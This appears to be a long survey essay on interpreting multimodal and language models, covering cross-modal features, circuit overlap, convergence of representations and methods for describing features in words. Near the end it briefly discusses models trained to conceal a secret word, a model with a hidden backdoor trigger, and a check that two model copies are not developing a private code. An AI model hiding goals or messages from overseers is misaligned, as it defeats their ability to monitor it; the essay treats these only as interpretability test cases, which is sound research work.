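Even a model trained to match images with text can have features that favour one of them. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, trained one autoencoder on both CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors. For each feature they calculated

image share = image activation ÷ (image activation + text activation)

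and averaged it over many image-caption pairs. A feature with an activation of 3 on an image and 1 on its caption has an image share of 0.75 for that pair.

The image-dominant features included one for repeating patterns of various shapes and colours, and another for objects that are partly ocean blue. The captions that activated these features had much less in common than the images did. The text-dominant features included one for strong emotion, which responded to phrases such as "most terrifying thing". The images that activated it showed a wide mix of objects. Features for outdoor scenery and for people doing sports or other activities responded consistently to both images and text.

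Yan and colleagues found that most features were cross-modal, but this largely follows from their definition. They counted a feature as cross-modal if its image share was within one standard deviation of the average, which would include about two thirds of the features in any bell-shaped distribution. The image share also measures only which modality dominates, so an image-dominant feature may still respond somewhat to text.

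They also removed groups of features and checked how well the remaining ones indicated a person's gender. For images, removing the image-dominant features lowered the probability assigned to the original gender label from 0.834 to 0.785, while removing the text-dominant ones lowered it to 0.828. For text, removing the text-dominant features lowered it from 0.709 to 0.639, and removing the image-dominant ones made no difference. These effects are small but in the expected direction.

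### Whether the same circuits do the work

*Same Task, Different Circuits* compares the circuits that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B use for text and image versions of five tasks. In the counting task, the model receives either a list such as "car flower banana" or a picture of the same objects, and has to say how many there are of one kind. The other tasks are arithmetic, naming an object's colour from its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene.

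For each version of each task, the team estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP neuron at every position. They then kept the smallest circuit that preserved more than 80 per cent of the model's performance by their measure. On average, the circuits contained 7 per cent of the components for text and 15 per cent for images, which occupy more positions.

They measured overlap by dividing the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit, then correcting for chance. Suppose two circuits have 100 components each and share 30. Together they contain 170 different components, so the raw overlap is 30 ÷ 170, or about 0.176. If random circuits of the same size overlap by 0.05, the corrected figure is (0.176 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 0.13.

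On average, text and image circuits shared 18 per cent of their components. The overlap was almost zero in the parts that process the list or picture, 12 per cent in those that process the question, and 38 per cent at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The low overlap for the question is surprising because its wording is almost the same in the text and image versions.

Yet the parts of the two circuits that handle questions and answers are interchangeable, so the model apparently has several sets of components that can do the same job. This makes the 18 per cent figure hard to interpret, because two wordings of the same text task might also use fairly different components. Comparing two such wordings would show how much of the difference is due to images. The result for the parts that handle the picture and the list is clearer, since swapping them worked no better than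 using random components.

The team also found that visual tokens become more like the matching text in later layers, after the model has moved much of their information elsewhere. Copying the later versions of the tokens back into earlier layers raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32 per cent of the gap with text. Copying usually helped less on the text tasks, so the extra processing alone doesn't seem to explain the gain.

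#### Recalling facts from a picture

A similar delay may explain why some models can recall a fact about something when given its name but not when given its picture. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on questions such as which country a pictured glacier is in. They kept only questions where the model had correctly identified what the picture showed, and collected 1,000 of these for each model. They compared each model that had been built from an existing language model with that language model, which was given the name in text.

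Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. This selection shows the range:

| Model | Correct with the name in text | Correct with a picture | Correct with a picture and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% |

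The proposed explanation is that the model must first recognise the subject of the picture, such as the Perito Moreno Glacier, and then retrieve the fact that the glacier is in Argentina. In language models, early MLP layers do much of this retrieval at the token positions of the name. If a vision-language model recognises the glacier only in its middle layers, those early layers have already run.

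Three experiments support this. The first estimated which layers mattered for the answer. The text models used early layers at the name and later layers at the end of the question. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the same two sites when given pictures, but three LLaVA-style models had only the later one.

In the second, the team trained probes to identify the pictured object from the activations at each layer. The probes did well throughout Gemma and Qwen, but in the LLaVA-style models they did poorly until the middle-to-late layers.

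In a third, causal experiment, the team took questions that a LLaVA-style model got wrong and its original language model got right, then copied the language model's early MLP outputs into the vision-language model. This recovered 35 per cent of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16 per cent when they copied the outputs to random positions. Early retrieval is therefore part of the problem. Most of the loss remained, but fine-tuning had also changed the LLaVA models' language weights, so a perfect transplant may not have been possible.

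Asking for written reasoning often helps because the model can write the name before it retrieves the fact. Written reasoning also helped text-only models, though usually less.

These results may be compatible with the low overlap between circuits, even though both studies tested Gemma-3-12B on recalling facts. *Too Late to Recall* compared whole MLP and attention layers and found the same pathway for names and pictures, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* compared individual heads and neurons and found separate circuits. Names and pictures could use the same layers but mostly different neurons within them, in which case whether Gemma "shares a circuit" depends on how finely we divide the model.

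#### Tracing the features in between

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* examines Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, in more detail. The team trained a *transcoder* for each of the language model's 34 layers. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, which lets researchers trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Each transcoder could use 48 features at a time. The team calculated how strongly features influenced one another for a given image and prompt, then grouped related features by hand.

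Visual and verbal features were mostly separate before around layer 20, where features combining the two first appeared. For example, when the model received a picture of "1 + 2", its middle layers contained visual features for the numeral 3, which suggests that it did part of the sum without first converting the picture into words. The team acknowledges, though, that it is hard to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from those that represent its result.

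In a causal test, the researchers gave the model an image of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found for Earth. The later features and the output then changed to Earth.

They also argue that Gemma keeps a separate visual space deep into the network, because an image of Mars activated a "space shuttle" feature, and sea otters, seals and beavers activated similar features. These examples are less convincing. Mars doesn't look like a space shuttle, so the two are probably linked by meaning, and the three animals also share more than their looks, since they are all mammals that swim. Pairs that look alike but have unrelated meanings would be a better test. The study covers one model, and because people labelled the circuits by hand, it is hard to estimate how often the method finds or misses such circuits.

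#### Instructions given to robots

Models that control robots can be used to test whether words connect with what the cameras show. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* studies two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which each have a vision-language model and a separate module that generates movements. The researchers sampled 10,000 moments from demonstrations of ten tasks and changed the instruction by substituting a synonym, substituting a more general word (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction, naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the instruction. They then patched activations in the movement module to find where each change mattered.

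Both models reacted strongly when the instruction was missing or its directions were reversed, but much less when it named an object that wasn't in the scene. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. We would expect a much larger effect if the model were matching the noun with the scene. However, the ten tasks have simple scenes, and the layout alone may reveal what the robot is supposed to do. The researchers also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they could detect that an instruction influenced the model but not whether the model had understood it.

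The study also tests *attribution patching*, a shortcut used in both circuit comparisons above. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, which is much faster than making every replacement. Its estimates correlated with the results of activation patching at 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign. This is a reason to check important components directly, though it doesn't show that the shortcut failed in Qwen or Gemma. *Too Late to Recall* also created its damaged inputs with random noise, which gave misleading results in BLIP. Its transplant experiment is better evidence because it depends less on either method.

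### Whether separate models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger idea, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which applies even to models that receive only text or only images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the hypothesis that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, whatever kind of data they use. If this were fully true, studying a language model would reveal much about how a vision model represents the same things.

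#### Comparing neighbours

Two separately trained models have different coordinates, and often activations of different lengths, so researchers can't compare their features directly. Instead, Huh and colleagues compared which items each model places close together:

1. Take 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. For each image, find the ten most similar images according to a vision model.
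3. For its caption, find the ten most similar captions according to a language model.
4. Count how many image-caption pairs are in both lists, divide by ten, and average the results.

The score is the average fraction of the ten neighbours that two models share. Koepke and colleagues report a score of 0.135 for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, or 1.35 shared neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues also found that stronger language models had higher scores, which suggested that models were converging as they improved. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the structure shared by vision and language models reflects fine distinctions that people also make.

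#### What happens with more images

In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may match an item to the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. For a photograph of a red sports car, that might be the only other car. With millions of images, the two models can disagree even though both matches are sensible, because the vision model matches the photograph to a car in the same pose and the language model matches it to a caption about the same make.

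Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding more candidates. With 15 million, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLlama fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. But pairs of models that handle the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 when the team enlarged the collection in the same way, so the test isn't too hard for every pair of models.

When the team enlarged the collection but kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of it, the agreement between text and images stayed stable. The original score used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 per cent, so it seems to show that the models agree about broad categories, but not that they arrange the members of a category in the same way.

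Short captions leave out details such as pose, which could prevent any language model from matching the vision model. To address this, the team had the AI model Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The team then compared each model's full ordering of the distances between pictures. On this measure, vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models, compared with 83 to 92 per cent on a measure dominated by the broadest differences.

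Within single ImageNet categories, agreement between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between vision models, well above the figure for the full ordering. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that agreement gets worse as the details get finer. Vision and language models evidently share some fine structure too, at least when the captions are detailed.

#### Scores that rise with the size of the model

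Larger models can also score higher by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some similarity measures rise with the number of values in an activation, even for unrelated data. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 random scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

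Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that the pairs no longer matched, then redoing the search for the best layers and recalculating the scores. They counted only scores above what shuffled data would normally produce as agreement. After this correction, convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall structure, but the agreement about neighbours remained. They therefore proposed a weaker *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near one another but not on how far apart they are.

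Two models can agree on every item's nearest neighbour but not on the distances between items. For example, one model might place a cat, a dog and a car at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, while another places them at 0, 1 and 3. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks such standards of agreement from weak to strong. The original hypothesis is that models agree by the strongest standard, but the evidence for it is neighbour overlap, which is one of the weakest.

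Koepke and colleagues think that even the Aristotelian version overstates the evidence, because its neighbours come from the same small collections and so are close only in a broad sense. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds that, without a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared view of reality. It suggests looking at how models use their representations in tasks. This could matter because, in the robot study, reversing a direction had one of the largest effects on GR00T but barely changed a standard similarity measure.

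#### Whether better language models still align better

The trend with model strength has also become less clear. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the alignment of recent ones with DINOv2 levelled off, breaking the original trend, when strength was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when strength was measured by two older measures of language prediction and common sense.

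Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They suspected that the Wikipedia captions were too short and noisy, so they compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on several collections of captioned images. On the Wikipedia images, alignment correlated at 0.46 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On a collection with careful, detailed captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with scores on a test of mathematics, which has less to do with what things look like.

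For comparison, Herbst and colleagues also found that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, while models of the same modality scored around 0.5. The separate models scored higher than the two halves of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. A model can therefore connect pictures with words without a high score.

These tests used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they support convergence on broad structure but don't answer the criticism about larger collections. People's choices may also explain part of the broad agreement, because human categories influenced which images DINOv2 was trained on, and people tend to photograph and write about the same things. To separate this influence from the effect of the world itself, researchers could use images that nobody selected by category or subject, such as frames from cameras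 left running outdoors.

### What natively multimodal models might change

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that learned language first and images later. *Natively multimodal* models learn both from the start, which could make them more likely to develop shared features and circuits. The tests of factual recall fit this idea. Both Gemma 3 models that *Too Late to Recall* tested did equally well with names and pictures, and the three other native models lost only three or four percentage points with pictures.

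But native training may not be necessary. Qwen2.5-VL started from a text model and then trained on more than 4 trillion multimodal tokens. Its 7-billion-parameter version lost only two points, which could be chance, and its largest version did slightly better with pictures than its original language model did with names. The amount of joint training may therefore matter more than whether the model is trained jointly from the start.

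Native multimodal training doesn't seem to fully merge text and image processing. Gemma-3-12B had largely separate circuits for text and images, and most visual and verbal features in Gemma-3-4B stayed separate until layer 20. However, Gemma 3 is only partly native, because its images first pass through SigLIP, an encoder trained separately on captioned images. A model trained from the start to process pixels and text in the same layers would be a better test.

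Text-only dictionaries could be less useful for models that process both text and images. In Gemma-3-4B, transcoders trained on text and images explained more of the MLP output than transcoders trained only on text, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. But each kind was tested on the data it was trained on, so this isn't a direct comparison. A better experiment would test both on the same images, and repeat the test at several points during the model's training to find out whether features for things and their names start separately and merge, or develop together.

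## Whether words can express what a network represents

People who study image models still tend to explain them in words. They call one feature "rabbit" and another "fluffy", even if the network was trained without text. The vocabulary question is whether words are good enough for this. The answer depends partly on how researchers arrive at their labels, because a poor label may result from a poor method rather than a lack of suitable words.

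### Matching attention heads to sentences

CLIP is the easiest image model to label with words, because its text encoder places sentences in the same space as images. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this shared space to label attention heads in the image encoder. CLIP's final image vector is a sum of contributions from its layers, and most of the direct contribution comes from the last four attention layers. Each attention layer's contribution is a sum over its heads, so the researchers could compare each head's contribution with sentences.

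Their algorithm, TEXTSPAN, labels a head as follows:

1. Run many images through CLIP and record the vector that the head contributes for each one.
2. Encode a pool of candidate descriptions. The team used 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT.
3. Take the inner product of every sentence with every recorded vector, and pick the sentence whose scores vary most from image to image.
4. Remove that sentence's direction from the recorded vectors and from the other sentences.
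5. Repeat until the list is long enough. The team tried lists of 10 to 60 sentences.

Step 4 keeps the list from filling with synonyms. Suppose a head's vectors for four pictures are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains "a red photo" at (1, 0), "a crimson photo" at (0.9, 0.1) and "a round object" at (0, 1). "Red" scores 3, 3, −3 and −3, which is the widest spread, so the algorithm picks it. "Crimson" has the next widest, from 2.8 to −2.8. But after step 4 removes the "red" direction, "crimson" shrinks to (0, 0.1) and scores only ±0.1, while "round" still scores ±1, so the algorithm picks "round" next.

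Some heads had a clear theme. The top sentences for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads specialized in colours, numbers of objects, letters or places.

To test the labels, the team kept only the part of each head's output that its 60 sentences could express. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.25 to 72.77 per cent. This small drop is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because a head in this model can vary in only 64 dimensions, so 60 different directions of almost any kind would preserve most of its output. ChatGPT's sentences also did better than common English words or random vectors at every list length, which is stronger evidence.

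In a stronger test, Gandelsman and colleagues used the labels to change what CLIP does. The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, and models often misclassify a waterbird shown on land. The researchers removed the direct contributions of the heads they had labelled as dealing with location. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for the best of five random removals. In the largest model they tried, it rose only from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent.

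TEXTSPAN can return only sentences from its pool, and it always returns some, even if none fit. The team acknowledges that many heads had no clear role and that one possible reason is a description missing from the pool. They had also asked ChatGPT for more sentences about patterns they had already noticed, such as colours, so their expectations shaped the pool. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extends the method to several versions of CLIP and adds a second step of description, in which ChatGPT, given five hand-labelled examples, names the property that each head's sentences share.

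DINOv2 has no text encoder to turn sentences into vectors. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph describes two ways around this. Researchers can train a new text encoder to fit the frozen image model, or train a small network, called an adapter, that converts the image model's vectors into CLIP's. The adapter takes fewer resources to train, but it brings in CLIP's biases, and distinctions that DINOv2 makes and CLIP doesn't would probably be lost.

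### Captioning images and steering features

Captioning does not require a shared space. A researcher finds the images that activate a feature most strongly, shows them to a vision-language model, and asks what they have in common. The researcher can also mark where the feature is active, with a heatmap or by masking everything else.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that needs no example images in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They give a vision-language model a blank white picture, add one feature's direction to the image encoder's activations at every position, and ask the model what it sees. If the feature stands for branches, the model should describe branches. They also tried a hybrid method that adds the feature while showing the model the images that most activate it.

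They tested these methods on sparse autoencoder features from the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. In one test, an image generator drew pictures from each description. The score is the chance that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so a score of 0.5 would mean the description is useless.

| Method | What the model receives | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
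|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | A blank image, with the feature added | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Captioning | Five top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid | Five top images with heatmaps, with the feature added | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst here, but it did about as well as captioning when the test was whether a description picked out the right part of a picture. Random directions of the same length did much worse than real features, so the descriptions depend on the feature. The descriptions also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. This suggests that some of the bad labels came from a weak language model, and that labels may improve without any change in the image model.

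Captions were also better when steering had independently produced a similar description, so a researcher with thousands of features can start by checking those where the two methods disagree.

### How labels go wrong

In one of Joseph's examples, a feature was active on the branches in the background of a set of pictures, but GPT-4o described the active region as the faces and bodies of birds, a rabbit's face and a dog's body. In another case, a feature was active on leaves, but the model kept naming the frogs sitting on them. Masking the frogs didn't solve the problem, because the model then often had too little context to identify what was left.

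Ferrando and colleagues found the same error on a larger scale. They examined the 300 features on which steering and captioning differed most in how well they picked out the right region. In both models, captioning with heatmaps named an animal for 125 of these features where steering had described a background. With masks, the count fell to 23 in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. The error is presumably rarer among features in general, because the team selected those with the largest differences between methods. The hybrid had the best overall scores but made the error almost as often as captioning with heatmaps, 116 and 117 times.

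Labels can also be too narrow or too broad. Joseph's example is a neuron for dogs in general that someone labels "Border Collie", or a Border Collie neuron that someone labels "dog". Testing the label with generated images can catch the second mistake but not the first. If the label is too broad, the image generator produces poodles and terriers that don't activate the Border Collie neuron, so the score drops. If the label is too narrow, the generator produces Border Collies, which all activate the dog neuron, so the label gets an excellent score. A test that looks for Border Collies in the neuron's own top images would reveal this mistake, provided that those images include other breeds.

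The generated pictures can mislead. When Joseph turned the label "image of a ship" back into pictures, some were cartoon ships, unlike the photographs that had activated the feature. The images that activate a neuron most strongly are also only part of the evidence, since a neuron may respond to different things at different strengths. Joseph suggests captioning images from across the full range of activation.

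The method produced the wrong words in all of these cases, but the mistakes don't show that words are inadequate, because "branches", "leaves" and "dog" are all ordinary words.

### The argument from nameless concepts

The reader who supported Joseph's project in 2024 saw a deeper problem. They coined the word "frobnoloid" for a hypothetical kind of thing that has no standard name but that a language model recognises because doing so is useful. Researchers look for the circuit that identifies indirect objects because grammar already has that term, but nobody looks for one that identifies frobnoloids. When a model's workings don't match familiar concepts, researchers tend to blame their methods or call the model bizarre.

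The argument has three premises: networks use concepts that we have no words for, this is easy to miss in language because language is familiar, and images make it noticeable. Its supporter concluded that image models are a good place to learn how to deal with such concepts.

#### Whether networks use concepts without names

Networks certainly represent some things that no single word expresses. InceptionV1 has detectors for curves of a particular radius and orientation, and DINOv2 has features that are active everywhere in an image except on a given object. English has no word for either, but a phrase can describe each. The lack of a word is a problem for interpretation only if there are features that even a long phrase can't capture.

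Ferrando and colleagues' results set a rough upper limit on how common frobnoloids might be in one layer of Gemma 3's image encoder. Of the 7,690 features that were ever active, about 5,000 had at least one description that passed the team's two cutoffs, which were themselves a matter of judgement. The remaining third could include some frobnoloids, but it could also include features with an easy description that all three methods missed, or directions that the autoencoder produced and the network doesn't use.

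Researchers could tell these cases apart by showing people examples of a feature and asking them to predict which new images activate it. If people can do this but can't write a description that lets others do it, the feature is a real concept that lacks words. If they can't predict it either, the problem goes beyond vocabulary.

#### Whether familiar words hide them

Labelling methods hide gaps in our vocabulary because they nearly always return a fluent label. TEXTSPAN picks the best sentences available, and a captioning model asked what five pictures share will usually name something. The supporter also noted that researchers tend to call a feature "interpretable" when it matches a concept they already have, so they may count a consistent but unfamiliar feature as a failure.

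However, this also happens with vision models, because pictures are full of things with names, and both people and models name those first. For years people described one neuron in InceptionV1 as responding to cats and cars, before Cammarata suggested that it detects V shapes. In Joseph's examples, the captioning model focused on familiar animals rather than the leaves and branches.

#### Whether images expose them

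The supporter was thinking of models that generate images. They accepted that a classifier's features often have obvious names, such as "floppy ear", because its categories do. But when they looked at an image generator's output, they kept noticing skills that they couldn't put into words. They granted that photographers, artists and lighting experts might have words for some of them, but doubted that these would cover much. Joseph had similar intuitions, partly because language already divides the world into human concepts.

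This is a fair description of what it is like to look at pictures, but it is weak evidence about features. A model that handles reflections well may not have a single nameless feature for them. Some visual features that sound hard to name are also easy to describe. Ferrando and colleagues found one in Gemma 3 that seems to represent depth, and the description they got by steering was of a blurred background "creating a sense of depth and indistinctness".

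Text models can also represent concepts that people have no words for, though images may make the lack of words easier to notice. For example, some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features respond to ranges of line length that nobody had named. To show that nameless concepts are more common in vision, researchers would have to test the features of a text model and an image model in the same way and compare how many lack a workable description.

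### Teaching a concept without naming it

People learn many things from examples before they can explain them, as chess players routinely do by solving puzzles on a theme. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) used puzzles to teach grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, the chess program that learned by playing against itself.

To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a direction *v* in its activations such that

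*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every move, where *z*⁺ is the activation along the preferred line and *z*⁻ the activation along a worse one. They also kept *v* sparse, so that it used few neurons. For some concepts the inequality runs the other way, because the point of the plan is to avoid something.

This produced a large number of candidates, many of them already known or relevant to only one position. To filter them, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each candidate concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could.

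Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

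All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the numbers are small, and one grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have learned something about AlphaZero's general style. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They did run the comparison with the neural network, and it learned much more from positions chosen for the concept than from random ones.

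Learning also failed in some cases. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position where AlphaZero was a pawn down and playing for space. Later, in a new position based on the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because the opponent could try to keep extra material.

The researchers taught the concepts through examples, so they didn't need new words, but they could still say a good deal about the concepts afterwards. They described one as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, combined with exploiting tactical weaknesses. In one puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreats, because the advanced pawn will be a weakness later. A chess player can follow this explanation of a single move. The general description is so broad that a player could hardly use it to choose a move, yet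 the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

This fits the strong version of the claim that words are inadequate less well than the weak version, which says that descriptions exist but aren't much use. But it can't rule out the strong version, because the filter removed every concept that another network couldn't learn from examples. Any concepts that people can't understand would probably have been among those removed.

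### Descriptions in prose

If short labels are too crude, longer descriptions may work better. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) divides methods for describing activations in prose into two groups. Some insert an activation into an unmodified language model and ask the model about it, much as the steering method does with image features. Others train a model to describe the activation.

The best-known method that uses training comes from Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two modified copies of the language model under study. A *verbalizer* writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and a *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a good reconstruction. Both copies are first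 trained on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be tracking at a given point in a text.

The team measures success as

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

with both errors squared and averaged over many activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the text has accounted for 0.7 of the variance. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

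This measure compares activations and does not require the words to be true, so it does not show what share of an activation words can express. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation. A false description can do this, just as "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

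#### How researchers check the descriptions

The experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this objection. It compared a system trained in the usual way with one that started from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The first explained 0.70 of the variance and the second 0.68, although a lenient grader rejected 99.3 per cent of the second system's claims. The scores were likely close in part because both systems usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and most of the reconstruction depends on that quotation. Even in the normal system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during training. The experiment used a small model, and Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with 64 per cent of its claims about the theme of a text judged plausible, but only 24 per cent of those about details.

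Other checks are more encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the two copies might develop a private code, so they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text matters. Deleting true claims also did more damage on average than deleting false ones, though the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims.

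The verbalizer can do more than repeat the text the model is processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with models that had learned to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The text was identical for all three versions of a model and didn't contain the secret word, but the descriptions named the right word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions.

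The team at Anthropic also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. This worked about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but not that the description correctly identifies the kind of state. In a similar experiment, the team changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", and Claude gave more odd numbers. The state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit would have the same effect in all three cases.

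The clearest way to check a description is to use facts researchers know independently. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions therefore put into words something the model represented but couldn't readily report.

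A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims made the descriptions considerably more accurate. Applying the same reward throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. Longer training on reconstruction alone kept improving the reconstructions but made the descriptions less informative about the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer.

#### What prose might miss

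All these tests used language models reading text. Ferrando and colleagues suggest extending trained methods to vision-language models, which would be a harder test because an activation for a texture or a pose may have no obvious sentence to describe it. Images are another possible medium. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) uses a language model's activations but replaces the intermediate text with small images, and examines whether the pixels carry information beyond what the picture appears to show.

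Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". They give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model might be unable to state the trigger, even though other tools can detect it. But a model's failure to state something doesn't show that words can't express it. The trigger could be as simple as a particular date, which anyone who found it could write down.

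## The argument that perception is the more general problem

Joseph's reasons for thinking that language may be a special case of perception came mostly from Wittgenstein and Chomsky. Joseph gave them in loose prose in 2024, with examples from animals, wine tasting and make-up. As a list of premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language is one culture's way of dividing up what people perceive, and other ways are possible.
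2. Text therefore reaches a model already divided into human concepts.
3. Images, sound and other sensor data do not.
4. Future AI systems may sense things that people can't.
5. Methods that work on perception must therefore handle more than methods for text, so language is the easier special case.

The last step holds strictly only if every method adequate for perception is also adequate for text, but not the reverse.

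### The fruit bowl and the manifold

Joseph illustrates the first premise with a bowl of fruit on a table. There are many ways to describe it in English, more in all human languages, including any that lack the concepts of fruit and bowls, and still more in all possible languages. One language might have a word for each fruit and another a single word for a full bowl, and both could describe the scene accurately.

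Joseph proposed treating the relation between words and perception as a *manifold*, a smooth, often curved shape with any number of dimensions. The surface of a ball, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold. Joseph hoped this would help with two problems. One is how specific words are, since "a man holding an object" describes both a man with a teddy bear and a man with a gun. The other is unwanted associations, as with an image generator that always added salads to pictures of women. Joseph wondered whether modifying the manifold could separate the two.

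Joseph called these ideas intuitions that still needed formalising, and it isn't obvious how to formalise them. Ordinary sets are enough to describe the teddy bear example, because the pictures that fit "a man holding a teddy bear" are a subset of those that fit "a man holding an object". A manifold would add distances and smooth paths between pictures. But sentences are discrete, so the smooth structure would have to be on the perception side, and the pictures that fit "object" may not form one connected shape.

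The salads are a different kind of problem. Suppose a generator adds a salad to 60% of its pictures of women and 5% of its pictures of men. It can already draw women without salads, so a repair would change only how likely each picture is, not which pictures are possible. A useful formalisation would therefore need probabilities as well as a shape.

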